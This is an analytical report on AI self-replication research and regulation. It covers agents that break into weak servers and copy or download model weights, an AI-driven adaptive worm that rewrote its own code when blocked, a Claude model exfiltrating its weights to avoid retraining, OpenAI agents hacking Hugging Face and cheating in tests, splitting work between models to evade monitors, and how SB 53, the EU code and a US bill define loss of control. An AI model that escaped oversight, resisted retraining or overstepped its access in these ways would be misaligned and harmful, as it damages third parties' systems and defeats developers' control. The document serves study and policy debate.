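In another experiment, Air and colleagues gave one prompt to an agent in Canada that used Qwen3.6-27B. The agent broke into a server in the United States and copied its weights, harness and prompt there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was ready to continue.

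The agent could always get the weights from either the attacking machine or the public internet. In some runs, it downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the attacking machine, although nobody had suggested this. An agent built on public weights can therefore copy itself by sending only a small harness and a few pages of text, then downloading its model on the new machine, so a limit on outgoing data would hardly slow it down.

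The test servers were much easier targets than most real ones because each contained login details that gave control of the machine and had a chip that could run the model. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find such servers on the internet, which they think would probably be the main obstacle. Under the persistence condition for self-sovereign agents, copies that succeed in a third of their attempts would eventually die out unless each attacked more than three suitable servers, on average, before somebody removed it.

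These agents were also following instructions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. They also note that AISI saw no spontaneous replication attempts in its own tests. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents acting on their own. That seems right for now, since a criminal can supply both the goal and the first computer.

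### A worm that runs its own model

A computer worm is a program that spreads from one machine to another by itself. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws those attacks exploit stops them. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues from the University of Toronto and its partners described a worm that uses an AI agent to choose a different approach for each machine (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They tested it on an isolated virtual network and withheld the details that would help somebody build another.

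The network had 33 machines, including servers, workstations and simulated household devices. Each had at least one planted weakness, and none had active defences. Over 15 week-long runs, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines. In the run that the researchers present as representative, it reached 27 machines in five generations, so the longest chain of copies had five links. Only 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but other copies could try again after a failure.

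The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre chip. In the full design, a captured machine with a suitable chip runs the model and answers calls from copies on weaker machines. The researchers had only 30 chips, so in the main experiments a shared pool of those chips answered every copy's calls instead. In separate tests, installing the model on a captured machine worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The 27-machine run is therefore good evidence that the harness could spread, but it did not show a worm running entirely on captured chips.

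No AI company could stop the model calls of a worm that copied itself, weights included. The weights are public, so nobody can withdraw them. The calls go from one captured machine to another, so no provider sees them, and there is no account to close or spending limit to enforce. The owners of the captured machines and the people who run the network could stop the calls, but they may not know the worm is there.

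The worm would still need a machine able to run the model, and only five of the 33 machines counted as having a suitable chip. If defenders disconnected every machine that could run it, the copies elsewhere could make no new decisions. In the main experiments, the researchers could have done this in one step by switching off their own pool. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the captured machines would not neutralise the worm, but that is true only if a machine able to run the model survives somewhere.

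The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of model calls. This gives defenders more time than they have against an ordinary worm, although faster chips and models will shorten it. Guan and colleagues recommend installing security fixes faster and dividing networks so that a captured machine can reach few others. Their test network had no such divisions, which made it a worst case.

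Much of the worm's success seems to come from its harness. Guan and colleagues found that a simple harness failed quickly, so they built one that organised the agent's memory and supplied technical information the small model lacked. Someone with only the public weights would therefore still need a suitable harness to run the worm. Liu and Han, by contrast, found that a basic free harness worked about as well as the others for most coding tasks. The results probably differ because the worm's job is longer and its model is weaker.

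The worm sometimes rewrote its own code when something blocked it, so the researchers enforced every restriction from outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change it.

### Replication without a data centre

The worm and the Palisade agents need powerful chips, which most computers lack. Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They estimated in October that small models might be months away from copying themselves between devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

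Models with up to 30 billion weights could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, and stronger models completed the whole process. The tests were simplified, and some left out security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

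Such an agent would spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling every few days at best. If the number doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024). The owner of a smart oven is unlikely to notice that the oven is running a language model, and there would be no central service to switch off.

### What the agents did not have to steal

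Most of these experiments began after the step that weight containment is meant to prevent.

| Experiment | Where the weights were at the start | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | In a folder the agent could read | Log in to a second container, copy the folder and start the copy |
| AISI | On test servers, some with realistic protection | Complete separate tasks, including getting past the protection |
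| Zhang and colleagues | On the cluster, or at the model's provider | Tell the cluster to run more copies |
| Air and colleagues | On the attacking machine and on the public internet | Break into a weak server, then install and start the model |
| Guan and colleagues | Public, and already running on the researchers' chips | Break into weak machines and start copies there |
| Zhou and Freeman | Public, in the case of GLM-5.2 | Get a model running on new devices and spread in simplified tests |

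The results are therefore compatible with the view that a well-guarded company model could not escape. RepliBench gives this view some support, but its published results are from 2025, and the simulated server it used is a poor substitute for an AI company's network. It also does not settle Redwood Research's main worry, an agent that can edit the company's own code.

Meanwhile, the companies have lowered the priority of replication in their safety policies. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic once treated the ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024, and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. The lower priority is defensible if an agent really cannot get its own weights, because knowing how to install them is then of little use, but it makes less sense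 if the developer plans to publish them.

### How long guarding an ability helps

Guarding a model's weights keeps an ability scarce only until an open-weight model has it too. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to customers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

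The gap limits what a thief gains. If open-weight models catch up *L* months after a closed model's release, weights stolen *t* months after the release give the thief a lead of

*L* − *t* months.

If downloadable models trail the best ones by 6.5 months in hacking ability, stealing a model's weights on the day of its release gives the thief a 6.5-month lead, and stealing them four months later gives a lead of 2.5 months. After seven months, the thief could download a model about as good. RAND is right that a theft of weights is irreversible, but much of the advantage it gives is temporary. Guarding weights remains useful because companies keep releasing better models that are worth stealing.

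The delay from guarding an unreleased model is longer than either estimate, because both compare open-weight models with closed ones already on sale. If a company keeps a model to itself for four months before selling it, the gap in hacking ability grows from 6.5 months to 10.5. The gap may also depend on how well companies control their accounts. If the answers that Moonshot collected from Claude helped its Kimi models catch up, better detection of such collection might lengthen the gap.

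Open-weight models may already be able to break into a weak server and install a model there. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's tests within about two months of GPT-5.4's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was far ahead of both. Epoch AI's estimated lag of six to seven months suggests that open-weight models would catch up with it in August or September. Anthropic's finding in October that GLM-5.2 could replicate from start to finish fits this timing, although Anthropic's tests and Palisade's are not directly comparable.

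AISI calls the time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Six months is long enough for a well-run organisation to fix known flaws and divide up its network, which would hinder a self-copying agent whatever model it used. Six months is probably too short for people to replace millions of household devices that no longer receive security updates.

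## Experiments that reproduce an agent without copying its weights

The agents in the replication tests copied a model's weights or downloaded public ones. Two experiments from 2026 instead tried to reproduce an AI system by training another model to resemble it. In one, a character from online communities helped write the training examples for its successors. In the other, a language model wrote out a short program that trained its offspring from scratch.

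### A character that planned its own offspring

In 2025, some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o became attached to "awakened" characters, which spread as people shared the prompts that produced them. OpenAI largely stopped this by training its models against such characters, sending some conversations to a different model, and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat interface. Users who pasted old conversations into other models generally did not get the same character back.

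The persona experiment tested whether such a character could move if it had more help. The researchers chose a fairly popular prompt from Reddit, which tells the model that it is no longer just a simulation and exists to "become". They then took four steps:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means training a finished model further, on 224 conversations that expressed or defended the character's outlook. This produced the parent.
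2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained fine-tuning to the parent, asked what a successor should preserve, and turned the answers into a list of topics, behaviours, vocabulary and things to avoid.
3. Claude played the user in 50 new conversations based on this list, and the parent replied in character.
4. The researchers fine-tuned an unmodified GPT-4o on those 50 conversations alone. They also trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same conversations.

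The character decided much of what to pass on, but people designed the procedure and supplied the access to fine-tuning, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a character would try this on its own. The GPT-4o offspring had an advantage because the parent had begun as the same model, which made Llama the harder test.

### How closely the offspring resembled the parent

The researchers first measured how much each model favoured the character without its prompt. Each model read seven descriptions of what it might be, one of them the character, and rated a switch to each from −2 to +2. The score was the character's rating minus the average rating of the other six. Unmodified GPT-4o scored −1.08, the parent +0.88 and the GPT-4o offspring +1.38, so the offspring favoured the character more than its parent did.

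Llama moved only from +0.25 to +0.42, a gain of 0.17 points, compared with 2.46 for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the small gain to the training conversations, which contained GPT-4o's wording instead of Llama's own. With four trials per model, a change this small could also be due to chance.

In a second test, the parent and another model answered the same 50 questions, and the parent then tried to pick out its own answers. A score near 50% means it could not tell its answers from the other model's.

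| Model compared with the parent | Character's prompt | Parent picked its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The parent itself, as a control | Yes | 52% |
| Offspring on GPT-4o | Yes | 58% |
| Offspring on Llama | Yes | 52% |
| Unmodified GPT-4o | Yes | 22% |
| Offspring on GPT-4o | No | 98% |
| Unmodified GPT-4o | No | 100% |

The fourth row makes the first three much weaker evidence of successful reproduction. The parent mistook unmodified GPT-4o's answers for its own 78% of the time when GPT-4o was given the prompt, so most of the recognisable character apparently came from the prompt. The main results don't include an unmodified Llama with the prompt, so it is unclear whether Llama's training contributed anything to its 52%.

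The test was also too small to detect moderate differences reliably. A judge with a true accuracy of 65% would produce a statistically significant result in only about half of such tests. The result also depended on the wording of the instructions. Under an earlier version, the parent chose the Llama offspring over itself 74% of the time, apparently because it preferred exaggerated performances. After the researchers added a warning against exaggeration, the figure fell to 48%. The parent could probably still detect some difference between itself and the offspring.

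Nobody copied GPT-4o's weights in this experiment, so guarding them would not have kept the character off Llama. OpenAI could have stopped the parent and its GPT-4o offspring by refusing calls or fine-tuning jobs, but it cannot do this with a model that anyone can download. In 2025, OpenAI could suppress these characters partly because they ran well on its own models and other developers did not adopt them. However, the experiment mainly transferred a way of talking about itself to Llama, and the researchers did not test whether any skills transferred too.

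### Models that write a program for their offspring

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), each offspring starts with random weights. Its parent writes out a string of text, which Hintze calls a genome, and a controlled environment runs the string as a program that builds and trains the new model. The string is also the training text, so the new model learns to write it out in turn. A sandbox prevents offspring from reading their parents' model files, so everything they inherit has to pass through the string.

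Hintze tested this with tiny models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, which learned little besides their own genomes. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genomes. Hintze followed the simplest, which was 1,791 bytes long, for three generations of 20 offspring each. The generations had 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, and all the other offspring had errors that broke the program. When Hintze added text that the program ignored, a harmless error appeared in that text in one model. All 20 of that model's offspring inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

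A population of models can evolve when copies inherit errors. Hintze next started a population of 100 models from a deliberately poor copier and gave each the same computing budget. Models that copied themselves accurately and with little computation left more working descendants. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%, mainly because two useful errors spread through the population.

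Other lineages carried extra content. One began with 100 facts, such as the capital of France, but its survival did not depend on knowing them. After 300 steps, it correctly answered questions about 84 of them. Another carried instructions for a simple game of catching and avoiding blocks, and at each step Hintze continued with a high-scoring offspring that could still reproduce. The lineage's score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps. Meanwhile, an error in its training code doubled the computation needed to make each copy, which selection did not penalize.

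Once such a lineage is running, each generation trains its own weights, so no company's guarded weights are involved. These models are far too limited to act as general agents, but Hintze warns that someone could already evolve a tiny replicator to exploit a particular security weakness.

### Teaching a real model's offspring

A normal language model contains far too much information to fit into one string. For a more realistic test, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a pre-trained model with 600 million weights. Its genome contained a program that produced offspring by distillation. The program collected text from the parent and trained a new network to match the parent's probabilities for each next token.

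The child learned to copy the genome almost perfectly, but it learned much less of what its parent knew. Hintze measured the share of the parent's ability that it recovered on seven benchmarks:

(child's score − chance) ÷ (parent's score − chance)

On a test with four options, for example, guessing scores 25%. If the parent scores 61% and the child 37%, the child has recovered 12 of the parent's 36 points above guessing, or a third. The average recovery was also about a third after training on roughly 2 billion tokens, which took two days on one rented data-centre chip. The best-fitting curve levels off at 41%, but a straight line fits the results about as well, so it is unclear how much of the gap more training would close.

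Hintze showed that a real model can pass on a working genome, but not that it could start or sustain a lineage of capable descendants. Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write the genome until Hintze trained it to. The smallest model that wrote a working genome without this training had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. One child trained a grandchild, but Hintze measured only the first generation's abilities.

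The parent also has to keep running while the child trains, so a company that holds the only copy of a large model could interrupt the process by refusing calls. The company might not notice in time, since 2 billion tokens is about 2 million replies of 1,000 tokens each, fewer than Alibaba collected from Claude in a single day at the peak of its campaign. But a larger model would probably need far more text, and commercial customers do not normally receive the full list of probabilities that Hintze's method uses.

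### What makes two agents the same

The answer depends on whether "the same" means the same character, the same abilities or the same goals.

| Offspring | Character | Abilities | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona on GPT-4o | Very similar with the prompt | Presumably close to the parent's, since both began as GPT-4o | Not tested beyond its stated preference for the character |
| Persona on Llama | Similar with the prompt, weak without it | Presumably Llama's | Not tested beyond the same preference |
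| Hintze's tiny models | None to speak of | Copying and game-playing improved under selection, while unused facts decayed | None of their own, only the tasks Hintze selected for |
| Child of Qwen3-0.6B | Not tested | About a third of the parent's margin over chance | Not tested |

Philosophers also ask whether the offspring is the same individual. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that if language models have minds, a conversation that switches models probably contains two minds, one after the other. They cite an experiment in which Claude had planned "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the line. A different model that took over halfway through would receive the words already written but not the plan. It would have to read the text and make its own plan, perhaps to end on "habit".

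Beckmann and Butlin consider three accounts of what such a mind might be, two of which give a role to personas. All three tie the mind to a particular model, so the character on Llama would be a new individual however much it resembled its parent. Beckmann and Butlin accept that it is coherent to see a persona as only a personality, which many individuals can share, but they think there are also good reasons to locate minds where there are stable values and traits.

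*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes how similar systems are from how many there are, so two systems can have the same "functional self" and still be separate subjects whose welfare might matter. The distinction is also useful for security, because switching off one copy does not affect a similar copy elsewhere. For containment, however, it matters more whether the second agent can and will do the same things than whether it is the same individual.

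### How much of an agent text can carry

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents like OpenClaw, argues that these agents can spread without copying a model. About 50 kilobytes of text defines such an agent, so it could move itself to a rented server much as an OpenClaw owner can move an assistant to another computer.

Text can also carry some ability. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model begin a series of related tasks and another finish them. On online shopping tasks, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights scored nearly 50 points higher than one with 4 billion. When the small model inherited the large one's full history, it gained about 35 points and picked up habits such as checking its work. Such gains were smaller but persisted when Choi and colleagues compared only cases where both histories had the same earlier successes and failures.

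This benefit depended on keeping the full history. Across three kinds of task, the small model averaged 28.6% with the large model's full history and 14.7% with a summary. Long-running agents often have to summarise their histories, so they may lose much of the benefit of a stronger model's history. Stronger models generally performed worse after inheriting a weaker model's history.

Copying an agent's text to another model may not preserve its behavior, because models can respond differently to the same text. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models the same persona, rules and memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Over 5,760 runs, all three models generated statements that they would follow policy, but their decisions under pressure differed significantly for only some pairs of models. The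 persona and memories greatly improved one model's compliance and made almost no difference to the other two. Asking an agent about its values after moving it to another model is therefore a poor way to check whether those values were preserved.

Where the harness puts the text also matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a fault that, when a session resumed, removed a persona from an agent's standing instructions but left it in the agent's history. A single automated check-in could then make the agent identify itself as the underlying harness. After further conversation, 1 of 18 affected agents still spoke as the persona, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose instructions had stayed in place. Restoring the instructions brought the persona back.

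Goals written in text can last a long time, because a computer can copy a file exactly. But *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents will edit their own files and that the versions that spread best will become more common. Hintze's lineages suggest that a goal unrelated to spreading could then decay, much as the unused facts did. The descendants of an agent that began with a harmless assignment might no longer pursue it.

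Guarding the best weights would still limit what these agents could do, because an agent that had to move to a weaker public model would probably lose much of its skill at difficult work. The essay therefore describes the few companies with capable enough models as a good place to intervene, at least at first.

An agent might also divide its work between models. The persona researchers suggest that it could use an open-weight model for the planning that a monitor would flag, and send only narrow technical jobs to a better commercial model, much as the 2025 spying group did with Claude.

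## How laws define losing control of a model

Since 2025, lawmakers in California, the European Union and the US Congress have tried to define when a developer has lost control of a model. They disagree on whether a developer can lose control while the weights are still on its own servers.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to CalMatters (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

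The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* is only a bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives in July 2026.

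| | SB 53 | EU code, safety and security chapter | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Voluntary, under a binding law | Proposed |
| Protecting weights | Large developers publish a security plan for unreleased weights and follow it | Signatories protect weights against at least insiders and non-state attackers | No duty, except to preserve weights after a shutdown order |
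| Events to report | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, some deception of the developer | Serious incidents, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | Sabotaged shutdowns, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, hiding from monitors, loss of control |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days |
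| Stopping a model | No duty | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable | Be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the model down |

### What each text requires

SB 53 lets each developer choose how well to guard its weights and holds it to its published plan, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company could comply fully by promising and providing security at about RAND's SL2 level. The EU code has more detailed requirements, such as encryption and a register of every place where the weights are stored. It sensibly exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

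The Kill Switch Act does not require companies to prevent theft. Apart from sabotage of a shutdown instruction, all its reportable events concern what the model itself does, so a company would not have to report that a spy had copied the weights. Under SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, weight theft is reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Of the three, only the EU code requires companies to report a serious theft of weights even if it causes no further harm.

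The bill has the strongest rules on stopping a model. A company would have to be able to suspend a single account or a suspicious pattern of use, as well as the whole model. The homeland security secretary would also consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing inference or moving customers to an earlier version.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a similar rule, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and later signed SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

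These deadlines are mostly too long to help stop an agent. OpenAI had already ended the test runs by July 20, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. A five-day limit would have required a report by July 25, and a 15-day limit by August 4. Reports on this schedule are more useful for warning other companies and showing regulators which problems recur.

### One event under three definitions

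Suppose an agent doing an ordinary programming job for its developer copies its notes and a small harness to a rented computer. It then steals a customer's API key and uses it to keep calling the developer's model. Over three days it breaks into several companies' servers. The weights never move, nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $200,000.

**Under SB 53, the developer probably would not have to report this.** Nobody copied the weights, and weight theft and loss of control are reportable only if they result in death or injury. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a "catastrophic risk" only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

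The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the remaining possibility as a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The statute requires "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" and a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Calling the model with a customer's key arguably deceives the developer. It is much less clear whether three days of small break-ins show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to Pho, California concluded that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold.

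If a developer's own agent carried out several break-ins, the EU code would probably require the developer to report them within five days. This depends on whether the break-ins count as a "serious cybersecurity breach". They seem serious enough, and the code's examples include cyberattacks as well as the copying of weights.

Under the AI Act alone, the answer is less certain. Its definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and "serious harm to property or the environment". It does not mention security breaches. A company that had not signed the code could argue that $200,000 of repairs is not serious harm, though a theft of personal data might infringe people's rights.

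OpenAI seems to read the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack but did not report a case involving RubyGems, a public store of software. Independent researchers said OpenAI agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv also writes that OpenAI did not report its agents' use of the German wiki, which conflicts with the earlier account that the Commission received a report about it.

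According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies less reason to withhold one.

The agent was supposed to write software, but it broke into servers instead. Under the Kill Switch Act, the developer would have to report this within 15 days, because the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as a model pursuing "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The definition doesn't require injury, financial loss or movement of the weights.

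The result could change if a criminal had set up the harness. The bill does not define "operator", so a court might decide that the criminal was the operator and that the agent was pursuing the goal its operator intended. The 2025 spying campaign might therefore not count as a loss of control, even though Anthropic did not want it to happen. It is reasonable to distinguish misuse from misbehaviour, but the company may not know which it is facing when it discovers the calls.

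The definition is also very broad. If a company ran a million agent sessions a day and one in 10,000 pursued some unintended goal, it might have to report 100 incidents a day, most of them trivial. The bill forgives minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days, but limiting the definition to serious cases, such as unauthorised access to computers or credentials, would be better.

### The exception for testing

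The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers need some exception for testing because they deliberately tempt models to misbehave. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a British government finding that five leading models tried to cheat in 8–14% of hacking tests. If developers had to report every such case, they might test less.

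A test can still affect computers outside it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test with reduced safeguards, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have required a report. The exception also limits the government's emergency power, because the secretary can order a shutdown only after a covered incident.

A regulator could reply that the attack happened outside the test, because Hugging Face's servers were not part of ExploitGym. The bill's definitions make this reply weaker than it should be. They describe red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, which suggests that "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define, includes tests in uncontrolled environments.

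The lawmakers probably did not intend this result. Their draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, but they cited the incident when they introduced the bill on July 23. They could fix the problem by limiting the exception to conduct that affects only computers the developer owns or has permission to test.

The exception for "structured testing" also may not cover training, which is when OpenAI's agents began leaving unauthorised notes in the package store. The same behaviour might therefore have to be reported if it happened during training in May, but not if it happened during testing in July.

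SB 53 has a narrower exception, which excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym measured hacking, so the exception would probably not cover an agent that deceived its developer during that test.

The EU faces a similar problem because the AI Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. If the unreleased research model had carried out the attack without GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting it.

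### Rules about weights and rules about inference

Weights are a clearly defined thing for a law to protect. An inspector can list the servers that hold them, read the access records, and hire someone to try to steal a copy. None of this requires reading customers' conversations or deciding what an agent was trying to do. Weight rules also preserve the developer's ability to stop a model if ordered to.

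An inspector could have found OpenAI's weights secure throughout the attack on Hugging Face. Rules about inference can cover an agent like the one in that attack, as well as one that has moved its harness elsewhere. Developers already have most of the tools to enforce such rules, since they cancel keys and close accounts every day.

The larger problem is that an order could disrupt businesses that rely on a model, a concern raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The bill requires the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and it lets companies move essential work to a backup. A hospital, for example, would still need to have tested its backup before the order came.

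The penalties may also be too small to deter the largest developers. The maximum fine for disobeying an order is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company earning more than that from one model would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. The government could also go to court, which would probably be a more effective threat.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a provider has to inspect requests and connect accounts to find a stray agent, but some customers have arranged for it to keep none of their data. The bill does not require monitoring, and its reporting deadline starts only when a company "becomes aware" of an incident, so a company that monitors less would have less to report. Requiring automated checks for a few serious signs, such as stolen keys, would reduce the incentive to avoid monitoring without letting staff read everything.

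The bill would also let the homeland security secretary issue the order without a judge's approval, though the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in effect meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied and the company can go to federal court.

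An order could cut off users whom the secretary considers likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. A government could abuse that power against critics or companies it disliked, especially because the bill defines loss of control so broadly. The bill requires a proportionate response and a report to Congress, but a faster check would be better, such as having an order expire after a week unless a judge renews it.

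None of the three texts requires a developer to find and delete notes that an agent left on other people's computers, or to tell the owners about them. The bill would require the developer to notify the model's users and operators after a shutdown order, but a victim such as Hugging Face might be neither. An order to one developer also cannot stop an open-weight model from running on other people's machines.

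### The bill and the inquiries in late 2026

California has gone furthest in investigating OpenAI. Its Department of Justice began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its safety claims were deceptive and that its models could endanger the public (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A public nuisance claim does not depend on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

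Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. SB 53 may be easier to enforce on such promises than on incident reports, because a regulator only has to compare what OpenAI promised with what it published.

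OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law but in August asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On November 18, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

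On August 2, the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, gained the power to investigate and order corrections, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can also demand access to a model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses.

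The EU AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. According to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), it did so because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The request to Anthropic concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubt about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests.

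The Kill Switch Act has made little visible progress since it was introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23 as H.R. 9917. The House's official record shows no later version. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
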